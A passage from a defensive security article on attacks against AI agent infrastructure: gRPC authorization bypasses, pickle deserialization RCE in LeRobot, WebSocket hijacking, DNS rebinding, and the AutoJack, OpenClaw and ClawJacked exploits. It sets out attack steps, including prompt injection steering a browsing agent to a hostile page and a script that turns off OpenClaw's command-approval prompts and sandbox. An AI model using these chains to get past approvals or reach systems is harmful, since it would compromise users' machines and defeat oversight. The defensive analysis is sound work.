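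| Path in the request | Handler that the router finds | Does the deny rule match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/payments.Payments/PayInvoice` | `PayInvoice` | Yes | The server refuses the call |
| `payments.Payments/PayInvoice` | `PayInvoice` | No | The allow rule applies and the payment runs |

This flaw, CVE-2026-33186, resembles the mismatch between MCP's headers and body, except that the request contains only one name, which the same server reads in two ways. Encryption works normally, and the server correctly authenticates the calling agent.

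According to MITRE's *gRPC-Go has an authorization bypass via missing leading slash in :path* (2026), the flaw scores 9.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. It affects only servers that authorise calls by path, using either gRPC-Go's official `authz` package or a custom interceptor that reads the method name. The server's policy must also deny particular paths and allow everything else. Many gRPC-Go servers have no such policy, so the score overstates the danger to a typical server.

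The attacker must be able to send raw HTTP/2 frames, because ordinary gRPC clients add the slash automatically. An intruder who has taken over the reporting agent's machine can do this easily. Prompt injection alone would probably not be enough if the agent can reach the server only through an ordinary gRPC client, but an agent that can run code could build the malformed request itself. As of its 24 March 2026 assessment, CISA knew of no exploitation, but it judged that attackers could automate the attack.

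GitLab's *CVE-2026-33186* (2026) dates the advisory 18 March and recommends version 1.79.3 or later. That version rejects any request whose path lacks a leading slash, returning the error `Unimplemented` before the request reaches an interceptor or handler. Go programs contain compiled copies of the libraries they use, so an operator has to rebuild or replace each program. Running `go version -m` on a compiled program lists its library versions.

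For operators who cannot upgrade at once, MITRE lists three workarounds: an interceptor that validates the path, a proxy that normalises it, or a stricter policy. The validating interceptor has to run before the one that authorises calls. A stricter policy is worth adopting even after the upgrade:

```
allow   caller: reporting-agent   path: /payments.Payments/GetInvoice
allow   caller: invoice-agent     path: /payments.Payments/GetInvoice
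allow   caller: invoice-agent     path: /payments.Payments/PayInvoice
deny    everything else
```

The server now refuses any path in an unexpected form, just as a gateway with a list of permitted tool names refuses any name not on the list. It also refuses calls to new methods until somebody writes a rule allowing them.

### Streaming calls that skip the check

Some gRPC libraries require developers to intercept streaming calls separately. In gRPC-Go, developers register one interceptor for calls with a single request and response and another for calls that stream in either direction. The C# library has a separate function for each kind of call. Python and Java use one interceptor for every kind of call.

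Suppose the supplier writes its invoice agent in Go, offers A2A's gRPC binding, and installs its token check only for single-response calls. A2A's main methods would then behave as follows:

| A2A method | What it does | Response | Does the token check run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SendMessage` | Starts or continues a task | Single | Yes |
| `GetTask` | Reads a task | Single | Yes |
| `CancelTask` | Cancels a task | Single | Yes |
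| `SendStreamingMessage` | Starts or continues a task and sends updates | Stream | No |
| `SubscribeToTask` | Sends updates on an existing task | Stream | No |

If a server has an authentication interceptor for unary calls but none for streams, an outsider without a token gets `UNAUTHENTICATED` from `SendMessage` but can send the same message through `SendStreamingMessage`, and the agent will start work. An outsider who also knows the identifier of another customer's task may receive that customer's updates through `SubscribeToTask`. The server's reflection method is also a stream, so outsiders would be able to read the schema too.

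A developer could easily miss this, because the check works in a quick test with `SendMessage`. Registering both interceptors and having them call the same function fixes the problem. The automated test recommended for HTTP routes works here too. It should take its list of methods from the schema, so that it covers methods its author forgot.

Checks on streams are harder to write, even with both the unary and streaming interceptors in place. The streaming interceptor in gRPC-Go starts before the server has read any message. It can verify the token and the method path, but it cannot check an amount or a payee unless the developer wraps the stream in code that inspects each message as it arrives. A rule such as "no payment above 5,000 euros" is usually easier to enforce in the handler, which already receives the decoded message.

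### Typed messages with dangerous contents

gRPC messages follow a schema that gives every field a type, and the decoder rejects bytes that do not fit. It cannot tell whether a well-formed value is sensible. By default, for example, a number missing from a message decodes as zero in the current version of Protocol Buffers. If the payments company's handler treats a spending limit of zero as "no limit", a caller can remove the limit by leaving the field out. A text field for a payment reference will likewise accept a hidden instruction to an agent, because the instruction is valid text.

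The schema gives even less protection when a field has the type `bytes`, which can hold any data. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, has had this problem. It has nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). LeRobot can split the control of a robot between two machines that communicate over gRPC. A client on the robot sends camera images and other observations to a server with a powerful graphics processor. A model on the server, which roboticists call a policy, chooses the next movements, and the server sends them back.

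SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* traces the flaw through the code. The server opened its port with `add_insecure_port` and checked no credentials. The message specifying which model to load had a single `bytes` field containing a pickle, a Python format for saving and restoring objects. A pickle can make Python call functions while rebuilding the object, so whoever writes the pickle can run commands on the machine that loads it.

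An attack needed only one call:

1. The attacker connects to the server's port, which requires no certificate or token.
2. The attacker calls `SendPolicyInstructions` with a malicious pickle in the `bytes` field. The gRPC decoder accepts it, since any bytes are valid there.
3. The handler loads the pickle, and the attacker's command runs.
4. The handler checks whether the result is the type of object it expected, finds that it isn't, and returns an error.

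The type check came too late to prevent an attack. The `SendObservations` method had the same weakness. The robot was also vulnerable to the server, because its client loaded pickles returned by `GetActions`. Someone who took over one server could therefore run code on every robot that connected to it.

LeRobot's developers had some warning about pickle. Each use of it in the server's code carried a `# nosec` comment, which makes the security scanner Bandit ignore that line. SecureLayer7 also points out that Hugging Face itself created safetensors, a format for model data, to avoid the dangers of pickle. The examples in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* guide bind the server to loopback, but the guide also covers running the client and server on separate machines, and it has no warning about untrusted networks.

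MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.3 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. The flaw became public on 27 February 2026, and MITRE published the record on 23 April. The next day, CISA noted that a working demonstration of the attack existed.

The proposed fix removes the flaw by replacing pickle with safetensors for numerical arrays and JSON for everything else. Neither format can contain a function call. The fix also labels each message with a type that the receiver checks. SecureLayer7 claims that this label alone would have stopped the attack. That seems wrong, because an attacker could put the expected label on a malicious pickle.

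It is unclear whether the flaw has been patched. VulnCheck, in an advisory of the same title, said that the developers planned to fix it in version 0.6.0. They released that version on 7 July, but its announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. On 16 July, OSV's entry for CVE-2026-25874 (2026) still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and no fixed version. Version 0.6.0 probably fixes the flaw, but an operator should confirm that the installed server and client no longer call `pickle.loads` on data from the network.

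A new format doesn't authenticate anyone, so the port also needs TLS and a credential check. Mutual TLS alone would block clients without a valid certificate, but a compromised robot could still run commands on the server. Unsafe deserialisation like pickle's also occurs outside gRPC. OffSeq's *LMCache* (October 2026) reported that it allowed unauthenticated code execution in LMCache, a caching program for language models.

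### Schemas from untrusted sources

In LeRobot the danger was in the message, but a schema can be malicious too. For speed, the JavaScript Protocol Buffers library protobuf.js turns each schema into JavaScript functions that decode messages. Under CVE-2026-41242, an attacker could put code in a schema's type names, and protobuf.js would copy it into the generated function. The code ran when the program decoded an object using that schema (MITRE, 2026).

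The protobufjs project published its advisory on 16 April 2026. OSV's *Arbitrary code execution in protobufjs* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 under the older version of the severity scoring system, assuming an attacker with no privileges, and 9.4 under the newer version, assuming an attacker with a few. Versions 7.5.5 and 8.0.1 fix the flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2026-41242* also lists 6.11.6 as a fix for programs that still use the older series.

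Many JavaScript projects include protobuf.js indirectly, because gRPC tools and Google's cloud libraries depend on it. Most of these projects are probably not exploitable. Corgea explains that an attack works only if the program loads a schema that an attacker wrote or influenced, and then decodes a message with it. An ordinary gRPC client uses a schema that its developer packaged with the program, and a hostile message cannot change that schema.

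An agent that connects to unfamiliar services is more exposed. For example, a general-purpose client might download each server's schema through reflection, convert it for protobuf.js and offer the methods to a model as tools. A malicious server could supply the schema, and an unpatched client might run the server's code before the model had chosen any tool. Upgrading protobuf.js fixes this vulnerability. If an agent works with a known set of partners, its developer can avoid the wider risk of loading untrusted schemas by packaging reviewed schemas with the program and ignoring any that a server offers at run time.

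### Exhausting a server with cancelled calls

An attacker may only want to make the payments server unavailable. Each gRPC call uses one HTTP/2 stream, and servers limit how many streams each client can have open at once, often to about 100. A client that no longer needs a response can cancel its call by sending a small frame called `RST_STREAM`. The stream immediately stops counting toward the limit, even if the server is still working on the request.

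In 2023, attackers used a technique called Rapid Reset (CVE-2023-44487) to get around HTTP/2's limit on concurrent streams. The client opened a stream, sent a request, cancelled it and repeated this as fast as the connection allowed. It never had enough streams open to reach the limit, but the server kept starting new work. Google recorded an attack that peaked at 398 million requests per second in August. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed the technique together that October.

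gRPC-Go was vulnerable because cancelled calls let a client start more handlers than the configured limit allowed. Its developers fixed this in versions 1.56.3, 1.57.1 and 1.58.3 by counting handlers that were still running. An operator also has to set the limit, `MaxConcurrentStreams`, because gRPC-Go's default is so high that it has no practical effect.

Many other servers responded to Rapid Reset by counting stream cancellations and disconnecting clients that cancelled too often. In August 2025, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University disclosed MadeYouReset, an attack that bypasses this countermeasure. The attacker sends a valid request, then a frame that breaks one of HTTP/2's rules for that stream. The protocol requires the server to respond by resetting the stream itself. On a vulnerable server, the stream stops counting toward the limit on concurrent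 streams while work on the request continues, as in Rapid Reset. Because the client sends no cancellations, a server that counts only those does not detect the attack.

The general record is CVE-2025-8671, and several affected products have their own records. One is Netty, a networking library commonly used in Java gRPC servers, which was fixed in versions 4.1.124 and 4.2.4. Some Java programs use a gRPC package that bundles Netty, so their operators must update that package too. A server that limits the work actually in progress resists both attacks, whichever side resets the stream.

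Mutual TLS keeps outsiders from launching either attack, because the handshake has to succeed before the server processes any HTTP/2 frames. A token check helps less, because the server must read a request before it can reject the token, although it avoids running the handler. Neither measure stops attacks from a customer's agent that an intruder has taken over.

Cancelled calls can be especially expensive for agents. When a client resets a stream, gRPC signals the cancellation to the handler, but the developer has to write the code that responds to it. If the handler has already sent a long prompt to a paid model and ignores the signal, the operator pays for an unused answer. In A2A, continuing is often correct because a task can outlive the connection that started it, and a client that loses its connection can return with `SubscribeToTask`. An attacker with a valid credential could therefore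 repeatedly start tasks through `SendStreamingMessage` and drop the streams. Patched HTTP/2 software will not prevent this, so the supplier should also limit each customer's unfinished tasks and model spending.

### Google's case for gRPC under MCP

Google wants gRPC to become a transport for MCP. Moreno and Roth argue that this would help companies whose internal services already use gRPC. These companies currently need a gateway to translate MCP's JSON-RPC messages into gRPC calls. Removing it would leave them with one less program to maintain and eliminate the security risk that the gateway and the service interpret a request differently.

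The security benefits claimed for gRPC include mutual TLS and hooks for checking tokens. Both are useful, but an MCP server can already use them over HTTPS, and gRPC does not turn them on automatically. LeRobot used gRPC without either. Companies that already issue certificates to their gRPC services would gain the most from running MCP over gRPC, because an MCP server could use the same certificate system.

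Moreno and Roth also say that an operator could control access to individual methods or tools, for example by letting an agent call `ReadFile` but not `DeleteFile`. This is harder in the design that Google has since published. Bhardwaj's *A gRPC Transport for Model Context Protocol* describes a gRPC service called `Mcp` with methods such as `ListResources`, `GetPrompt` and `CallTool`. Every tool call uses the `CallTool` path, with the tool's name inside the message. A rule based on the path can therefore block all tool calls, but an interceptor has to read the message to permit one tool and forbid another. If developers copy the name into metadata to avoid this, the server will have to compare the copy with the name in the message, as it does with MCP's HTTP headers.

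Moreno and Roth claim that strict typing of messages "mitigates injection attacks" by rejecting malformed input. Typing can stop some attacks that rely on malformed data, such as text where a program expects a number, but it does not stop prompt injection, because the injected text is well formed. The same `CallTool` message type also has to carry the arguments for every tool, so the gRPC schema cannot describe each tool's arguments precisely, and the server must still check them against the tool's own schema.

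gRPC's deadlines and flow control offer some protection for availability. A deadline cancels a call that takes too long, and flow control prevents a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver. However, the client chooses the deadline, so a server that expects hostile clients needs its own maximum. Flow control limits the amount of data in transit, which doesn't help against reset attacks because they send very little data per request.

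The gRPC transport for MCP is still under development. In January 2026 Moreno and Roth promised a package "in the near future". Bhardwaj, a gRPC maintainer at Google, reported in mid-2026 that a Python version was in progress, with other languages and conformance tests to follow. SEP-2598, the proposal for pluggable transports in MCP, was under review. PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, lists *Model Context Protocol with gRPC Transport* at version 0.0.1. The download is about two kilobytes, too small to contain a working transport, and support is described as coming "soon".

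Google's design also replaces JSON-RPC messages with Protocol Buffers, which MCP's current rule for custom transports does not allow. Max Isbey of Anthropic, who has presented plans for MCP's software development kits, argues that sending JSON-RPC text inside gRPC would lose the main advantage of Protocol Buffers. The plan is to let developers replace the message format and the transport together.

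The third-party server listed on PkgStats already offers typed methods such as `CallTool` and an optional `Session` method that carries a two-way stream of JSON-RPC messages. If an operator blocks an agent from using `CallTool`, the agent might still be able to request the same tool through `Session`, unless the server also checks permissions inside the stream. An interceptor installed only for single-response calls would not run on `Session` calls. The package is at version 0.1, and its message format may change. A company that wants to use it now should probably disable `Session` if its clients don't need it, and check each tool's permissions in the code that runs the tool, because requests through either method reach that code.

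## Attacks on WebSocket connections and local services

Web pages cannot open a native gRPC connection, but a script on any page can ask the browser to open a WebSocket to any host the browser can reach, including the user's own machine. Suppose the employee has the purchasing dashboard open in one tab and visits `attacker.example` in another. The attacker's script requests a connection to the dashboard's server, and the browser sends this:

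```
GET /updates HTTP/1.1
Host: dashboard.manufacturer.example
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Sec-WebSocket-Version: 13
Sec-WebSocket-Key: <random value>
Origin: https://attacker.example
Cookie: session=<the employee's session>
```

Only the `Origin` header distinguishes this request from the real dashboard's. A server that does not check it will complete the handshake, and the attacker's script can then read the employee's updates and send "approve" for a waiting payment. This attack is called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

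With ordinary HTTP, the browser prevents much of this. Under the same-origin policy, a script cannot read a response from another origin unless the server permits it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) headers. Before sending certain cross-origin requests, such as a POST with a JSON body, the browser also asks the server's permission in a "preflight" request. Browsers apply neither rule to WebSockets. Luz (2026) states in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, without giving figures, that most WebSocket servers do not check the `Origin` header either.

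The server therefore has to compare the whole `Origin` value with a list of its own pages before it accepts the connection. A server that only looks for `manufacturer.example` somewhere in the header would accept `https://manufacturer.example.attacker.example`. The browser writes the header and a page's script cannot change it, but cloudstreet-dev's *CORS and WebSockets* points out that other programs can put anything there. The check therefore protects users from hostile pages but does not authenticate anyone.

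Cookie settings also help, because a browser doesn't send a cookie marked `SameSite=Lax` or `SameSite=Strict` in a handshake started by another site's page. But every subdomain of `manufacturer.example` counts as the same site, so an attacker who controls a forgotten subdomain can still use the employee's cookie. Ports make no difference either, so a page served from port 3000 on the employee's machine shares cookies with a dashboard on port 8081.

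### Sending a credential from a browser

A page's script cannot set an `Authorization` header because the browser's WebSocket interface accepts only an address and an optional list of subprotocols. Developers use four substitutes:

| Where the credential travels | Where it can leak | What the server still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | Logs that record all headers | `Origin`, because the browser may attach the cookie for a hostile page |
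| URL parameter | Server and proxy logs, error reports | That the token is recent and, ideally, unused |
| Subprotocol field | Logs that record all headers, and the server's reply if it repeats the token | That it selects a real subprotocol, not the token |
| First message | Logs of message contents, or a hostile server that the page connects to | Every connection, until the message arrives |

The subprotocol field lets the two sides agree on a message format. A script can also use it to send a token by listing the token as if it were a format name. The browser drops the connection unless the server selects one of the listed names, so the script should also list a real format name, and the server should select that one.

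Sending the token as a URL parameter is the easiest method to add, but also the most likely to leave the token in a log. AutoGen Studio, an interface for building agents, takes its WebSocket tokens this way. A safer version uses a ticket, which is a random value that the page gets through an ordinary authenticated request and then puts in the WebSocket URL. The ticket works once and expires in a few seconds, so anyone who later finds it in a log cannot use it.

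If the client sends its credential in the first message, the server has to accept the connection before authenticating the client. The server should refuse every other message until the credential arrives, close the connection if the client sends nothing for a few seconds, and limit how many unauthenticated connections can be open at once.

A hostile page can't read a token that the dashboard keeps in its own storage, so the last three methods resist cross-site hijacking even without an `Origin` check. For the employee's dashboard, a cookie with an exact `Origin` check is probably simplest, because the employee already logs in through the browser. Setting `HttpOnly` on the cookie also prevents scripts on the dashboard's own page from reading it.

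### Cross-site hijacking and DNS rebinding

Suppose the employee's computer also runs an MCP server on loopback, at port 8000, using Streamable HTTP and no authentication. A page on `attacker.example` cannot simply send it a tool call, because the browser would ask permission in a preflight request and the server would not grant it. DNS rebinding gets around this:

1. The employee opens a page at `http://attacker.example:8000`. The browser looks up the name and gets the public address of the attacker's server.
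2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address.
3. The page's script sends a request to `http://attacker.example:8000/mcp`. When the browser looks up the name again, it connects to the employee's own machine.
4. The scheme, host and port still match those of the page, so the browser treats the server as the same origin. It sends no preflight request and lets the script read the response.

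WebSocket attackers don't need rebinding, because they can connect to `ws://localhost:8000` directly. The two attacks produce different headers:

| | Cross-site WebSocket hijacking | DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|
| `Host` header | `localhost:8000` | `attacker.example:8000` |
| `Origin` header | `https://attacker.example` | `http://attacker.example:8000`, or missing on some GET requests |
| Local server's cookies | Sometimes included | Not included |
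| Most reliable header check | `Origin` against a fixed list | `Host` against a fixed list |

Checking the `Origin` header against a fixed list also catches rebinding when the header is present. But browsers usually omit `Origin` from same-origin GET requests, and many servers accept requests without it because command-line clients don't send it. The `Host` header always contains the name that the page used, which is the attacker's domain during rebinding. Only checking that `Origin` and `Host` match doesn't protect a server from rebinding, because both contain that domain.

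Requiring credentials or HTTPS on the local server also stops rebinding. Browsers store cookies by domain name, so they don't attach `localhost` cookies to a request for `attacker.example`, and a local server that requires any credential will reject the request. With HTTPS, the connection fails because the local server has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain.

### Unsafe defaults in MCP software

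MCP's transport rules require an `Origin` check, but for a long time many MCP server libraries left DNS rebinding protection off by default. This affected servers running on loopback over HTTP without authentication. The official Python SDK turned protection on by default in version 1.23.0, according to *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The TypeScript SDK followed in 1.24.0 (NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* describes the flaw), and the Go SDK in 1.4.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34742 Detail*. A separate Go library, mcp-go, had no `Host` check before version 0.56.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) dates that disclosure to 27 August 2026.

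The Go SDK now returns status 403 if a request arrives over loopback and its `Host` header names anything other than the local machine. This can also block legitimate requests from a reverse proxy on the same machine, which may forward them over loopback with the public hostname still in the header. The developer may then have to turn the protection off, in which case the proxy should check the hostname instead.

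Google took a weaker approach in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) explains that before version 0.25.0 an operator had no way to restrict the host. That version added an `--allowed-hosts` setting beside the existing `--allowed-origins`. Both default to `*`, which allows any value, so that existing installations keep working. The server prints a warning at startup if either is set to `*`. An operator who upgrades and does nothing else is therefore still vulnerable, even though a version scanner will report the flaw as fixed. The record scores the flaw at 9.4 out of 10, which seems fair for a toolbox that connects to production databases without requiring a login.

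The same program had a related flaw in its older SSE transport. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), Google's developers had added the settings for hosts and origins but left a fixed `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` header in the code that opens the stream. With that header, browsers let any page read the response regardless of the operator's settings, much as a leftover line undid the existing protection in PraisonAI's generated servers.

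### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack that started with a web page and ended with a command running on a developer's computer. The target was AutoGen Studio, which is a research prototype. The researchers named the attack AutoJack. It combined three weaknesses in the WebSocket that AutoGen Studio used to start MCP servers:

1. The connection relied on a list of permitted origins that contained only local addresses, and the attack got past it.
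2. The code that checks logins skipped every path beginning with `/api/mcp`, on the assumption that the WebSocket handler would check the login itself. The handler never did.
3. The handler read a command from a URL parameter and ran it. It was meant to start an MCP server over stdio, but nothing limited which program it could start.

The second weakness meant that an operator could not solve the problem by turning on authentication:

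| Authentication mode | REST interface protected? | MCP WebSocket protected? |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | No | No |
| `github` | Yes | No |
| `msal` (Microsoft login) | Yes | No |
| `firebase` (Google login) | Yes | No |

The code skipped these paths because middleware, which runs before a web framework's handlers, often cannot check a WebSocket handshake the way it checks an ordinary request. The developers planned to check the handshake in each handler instead. An operator who turned on GitHub login and tested the REST interface would have seen it reject anonymous requests, and might have assumed that the WebSocket did too.

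For the demonstration, the researchers wrote a small program that served a hostile page. They wrote another, called "Web Content Summarizer", that passed a URL from the user to MultimodalWebSurfer, an AutoGen agent that controls a headless browser. AutoGen Studio was running on the same machine, on its default port. A few seconds after the agent loaded the page, the AutoGen Studio process launched the Windows calculator with the developer's permissions. An attacker could have run a more harmful command in the same way.

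The page's script ran as soon as the browser loaded the page, before the model summarised anything, so the attack did not require the model to follow any instruction on the page. An attacker could use prompt injection to steer an agent to the page, or wait for a user to ask for a summary of it. Filters that look for injected instructions may catch the first case, but Microsoft acknowledges that its filter does not intercept the script once the page has loaded.

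The maintainers merged a fix on 11 March 2026, about three months before the attack became public. A client must now send the command to a separate route, `POST /api/mcp/ws/connect`. The server stores the command under a random identifier and deletes the identifier after one use. The WebSocket handler accepts only stored identifiers. The maintainers also removed `/api/mcp` from the list of paths that skip the login check.

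In `none` mode, the new route still requires no login, so the fix appears to depend on the browser blocking a hostile page from reading the identifier in the server's reply. DNS rebinding could defeat that protection if the server doesn't check the `Host` header, and any program on the machine can complete both steps. Microsoft recommends restricting which programs AutoGen Studio may start. An allowlist should specify complete commands where possible, because many MCP servers start through general-purpose launchers such as `python` or `npx`, which an attacker can use to run almost anything.

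### How the hostile page passed AutoJack's origin check

Microsoft's account of the first weakness is hard to reconcile with how browsers work. Microsoft lists the permitted origins as `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`, and says the page passed because the agent's browser was on the same machine. But the `Origin` header identifies where the page came from, regardless of which computer the browser runs on. The demonstration page was at `http://attacker.example`, so the agent's browser should have sent that value, as the developer's own browser would, and a server that enforced the list would have refused the connection.

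The explanation seems to confuse the `Origin` header with the network address. In an analysis of a different program, Luz explains that a browser connects to a local server from 127.0.0.1 whatever page it is showing, while `Origin` still contains the remote site's name. A server that checks only the network address therefore cannot distinguish a hostile page from a local tool.

The most likely explanation is that AutoGen Studio never applied its list to WebSockets. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", and the handler code it quotes contains no such check. An exact comparison against the list would also have blocked AutoGen Studio's own interface, whose origin, `http://localhost:8081`, includes the port number. The program uses the Python framework FastAPI, and the developers may have put the list in FastAPI's CORS settings. The code reproduced in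 FastAPI's *Middleware* uses that list to choose the headers on HTTP responses. It does not refuse connections, and browsers ignore those headers for WebSockets. Alternatively, the researchers may have served their test page from the local machine, which would have given it a local origin.

If the server never enforced the list, a developer could have triggered the attack without an agent by opening the hostile page in an ordinary browser, as long as that browser allows pages to connect to loopback. Microsoft's advice to keep AutoGen Studio away from browsing agents would then have been sound but incomplete, and the missing login check would have been the more serious weakness.

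### Which versions AutoJack affected

Microsoft states that the vulnerable WebSocket never appeared in a PyPI release. Its researchers downloaded version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and searched all 55 Python files without finding the MCP route. TechRadar repeated Microsoft's statement in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads*.

The Hacker News (2026) found the vulnerable handler in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Both were still available in June, and PyPI had no later build with the fix. Because pip skips pre-releases unless the user asks for them, most people who installed AutoGen Studio from PyPI were safe. Developers who chose either pre-release, or built the program from source before the fix, need to rebuild from source at commit `b047730` or later.

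Microsoft's post also contradicts itself on this point. It says the code that skips `/api/mcp` is from "the version on PyPI" and that its table of authentication modes applies to the released package, but Microsoft's search of the stable release found no mention of `/api/mcp`. The quoted code must have come from another build, perhaps one of the two pre-releases.

### OpenClaw's leaked token

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read messages, control applications and run commands. It had over 200,000 stars on GitHub by late February 2026. Its central program, the gateway, is a WebSocket server that listens on loopback at port 18789. Users control it through a web page, the Control UI, which sends a stored token in its first message.

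In the flaw CVE-2026-25253, the Control UI accepted the gateway's address from a parameter in its own URL. Anyone who clicked a crafted link therefore opened the genuine page, which saved the attacker's address, connected to it at once and sent it the token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how the finder turned this leak into control of the machine:

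1. The victim visits the attacker's page, which opens the crafted link in a background window and collects the token.
2. The attacker cannot reach the victim's gateway from the internet, so a script on the same page opens a WebSocket to it from the victim's browser. The gateway didn't check `Origin` and accepted the connection.
3. The script logs in with the stolen token, turns off the prompts that ask the user to approve dangerous commands, and moves command execution out of its container.
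4. It then runs a command directly on the victim's computer.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack worked even when the gateway listened only on loopback, because the victim's browser made the outbound connection. The third step exposes a separate design problem. OpenClaw's approval prompts and container protected the user from a misbehaving model, but the same token that ran the assistant could also turn them off. Requiring a separate confirmation outside the WebSocket for such changes would be safer.

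Version 2026.1.29 fixed the leak by asking the user to confirm any new gateway address. The fix doesn't invalidate stolen tokens, so affected users also needed to replace theirs. SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* describes the stricter check on the `Origin` header that OpenClaw added in later updates. The gateway rejects a connection if the header is missing or invalid. Otherwise, it accepts the connection only if the origin's host matches the `Host` header, both the origin and the request are local, or the operator has listed the origin.

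As SonicWall describes it, the rule that compares the two headers would accept a page that used DNS rebinding. The page would still have to log in, and the browser would not give it the token that the Control UI stored under a different origin. Therefore, only the gateway's credential would stop it, and another OpenClaw flaw had already shown how an attacker might guess that credential.

### ClawJacked

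Luz, who works at the security company Oasis Security, found the second flaw, which press reports call ClawJacked. Its identifier is CVE-2026-32025. It needed no crafted link or stolen token, but it worked only if the user had protected the gateway with a password instead of a long random token. Three checks were missing:

- The gateway examined `Origin` only when a client identified itself as the Control UI or the web chat. A script on a hostile page could call itself `cli`, the command-line client, and skip the check.
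- A new device normally needed the user's approval. The gateway approved it silently if the connection came from a loopback address, which is true of every page in the user's own browser.
- The gateway normally allowed ten password attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes. It did not count attempts from loopback at all.

In Luz's tests, a script in a browser tab tried more than 300 passwords a second. At that rate, it would finish a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute and a list of 100,000 in under six minutes. With the normal limit in place, the longer list would take more than a month. Once logged in, the script could read old conversations, send messages as the user's bot, run commands on connected devices where their policies allowed it, and schedule tasks that would keep running after the tab closed.

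The developers released a fix within 24 hours. PhoneWorld's *ClawJacked* reports that the fix tightened the WebSocket checks and limited password guessing over loopback, even where the settings exempt local connections. PhoneWorld gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but Luz and GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) give 2026.2.25. GitLab rates the flaw 7.5, lower than the 8.8 for the token leak, because the attacker has to guess the password. The lower score is reasonable if the password is strong, but too low if it appears on a list of common passwords.

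OpenClaw's developers made the same assumption about loopback in an optional browser extension. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23535 · Moltbot+1 · Moltbot+1*, the extension's local WebSocket checked that connections came from loopback but required no secret and did not block hostile pages. A hostile page could use the WebSocket to steal session cookies and run scripts in the user's other tabs.

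### Claude Code's editor extensions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a terminal and connects to the developer's code editor through an extension. The extension contained an MCP server that listened for WebSocket connections on loopback. In versions affected by CVE-2025-52882, the server checked neither `Origin` nor any credential. The port was random, but Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a script on a hostile page could try one port after another until one responded.

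The damage depended on the editor. According to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), an attacker could read any file and see which files were open in Visual Studio Code and related editors. The attacker could also run code if the victim had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, an attacker could see selected text, open files and syntax errors. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.24 of the Visual Studio Code extension and version 0.1.9 of the JetBrains one.

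The fixed extension requires a token, which it keeps in a file on the developer's machine. The terminal program reads the file and sends the token when it connects. A web page can still attempt a connection, but it cannot read the file. This works well because the terminal program is not a browser, so it avoids the credential problems a dashboard has.

### What can replace trust in loopback

A loopback address shows that a connection started on the same machine, but not which program made it or who caused the program to do so. Developers had good reasons to trust loopback. Other machines cannot reach a server that listens only there, the programs that can connect on a personal computer are mostly ones the owner chose to run, and users do not have to copy a password into a tool that is meant to start in seconds. But a browser runs code from every site its user visits, and an agent may run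 code or open pages because of text that a stranger wrote. Connections from both arrive from 127.0.0.1, as they would from any other local program.

Model Context Protocol guidance recommends stdio for local servers, because then only the client that started the server can send it messages. For servers that several programs must share, it suggests requiring a token or using a Unix socket. These and other replacements protect against different attackers:

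| Measure | Does it stop a hostile web page? | Does it stop an agent that can run code under the user's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Random token in a protected file | Yes | No, the agent can read the file |
| Unix socket | Yes, web pages cannot open one | No, the agent has the same permissions |
| Separate user account for the agent | Not by itself | Yes, if the token file or socket excludes that account |
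| Separate container or virtual machine for the agent | Only if the page is in the agent's browser | Yes, unless it shares the host's network or files |
| Browser's local-network permission | Sometimes | No |

A token is usually the best starting point, since it works with any protocol and any client. The server can generate one at random each time it starts, which avoids weak passwords like those in ClawJacked. A Unix socket connects programs on one machine through an entry in the file system instead of a network port, so the operating system can restrict it to certain users. Unix sockets don't suit a dashboard that runs in a browser.

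Running the agent's browser under a separate user account does not by itself stop it from opening `ws://localhost:8081`, because all accounts on a machine normally share one loopback address. The separate account helps only if the server also requires a secret that the account cannot read. A container or virtual machine normally has its own loopback address, so `localhost` inside it does not reach the host's services. Developers often remove this protection by giving a container the host's network to make setup easier.

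Browser makers have also begun to ask the user before a public page can contact local addresses. Luz surveyed this in February 2026:

| Browser | Protection for local WebSocket servers, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Edge | None. The permission prompt covered ordinary requests but not WebSockets |
| Firefox | A permission prompt that included WebSockets, on by default only for users with strict tracking protection |
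| Safari | No prompt, but it blocked unencrypted WebSockets from any HTTPS page |

Chrome's developers had promised to cover WebSockets "soon", so the gap may have narrowed since. The prompts also interrupt legitimate tools. In *LangGraph CLI cors issue*, a post on an agent developers' forum, a user reports that a hosted interface suddenly could not reach an agent server on the user's machine. Adding the interface to the server's list of permitted origins did not help. The error message mentions a denied permission, which suggests that the browser blocked the request before the server's settings could take effect.

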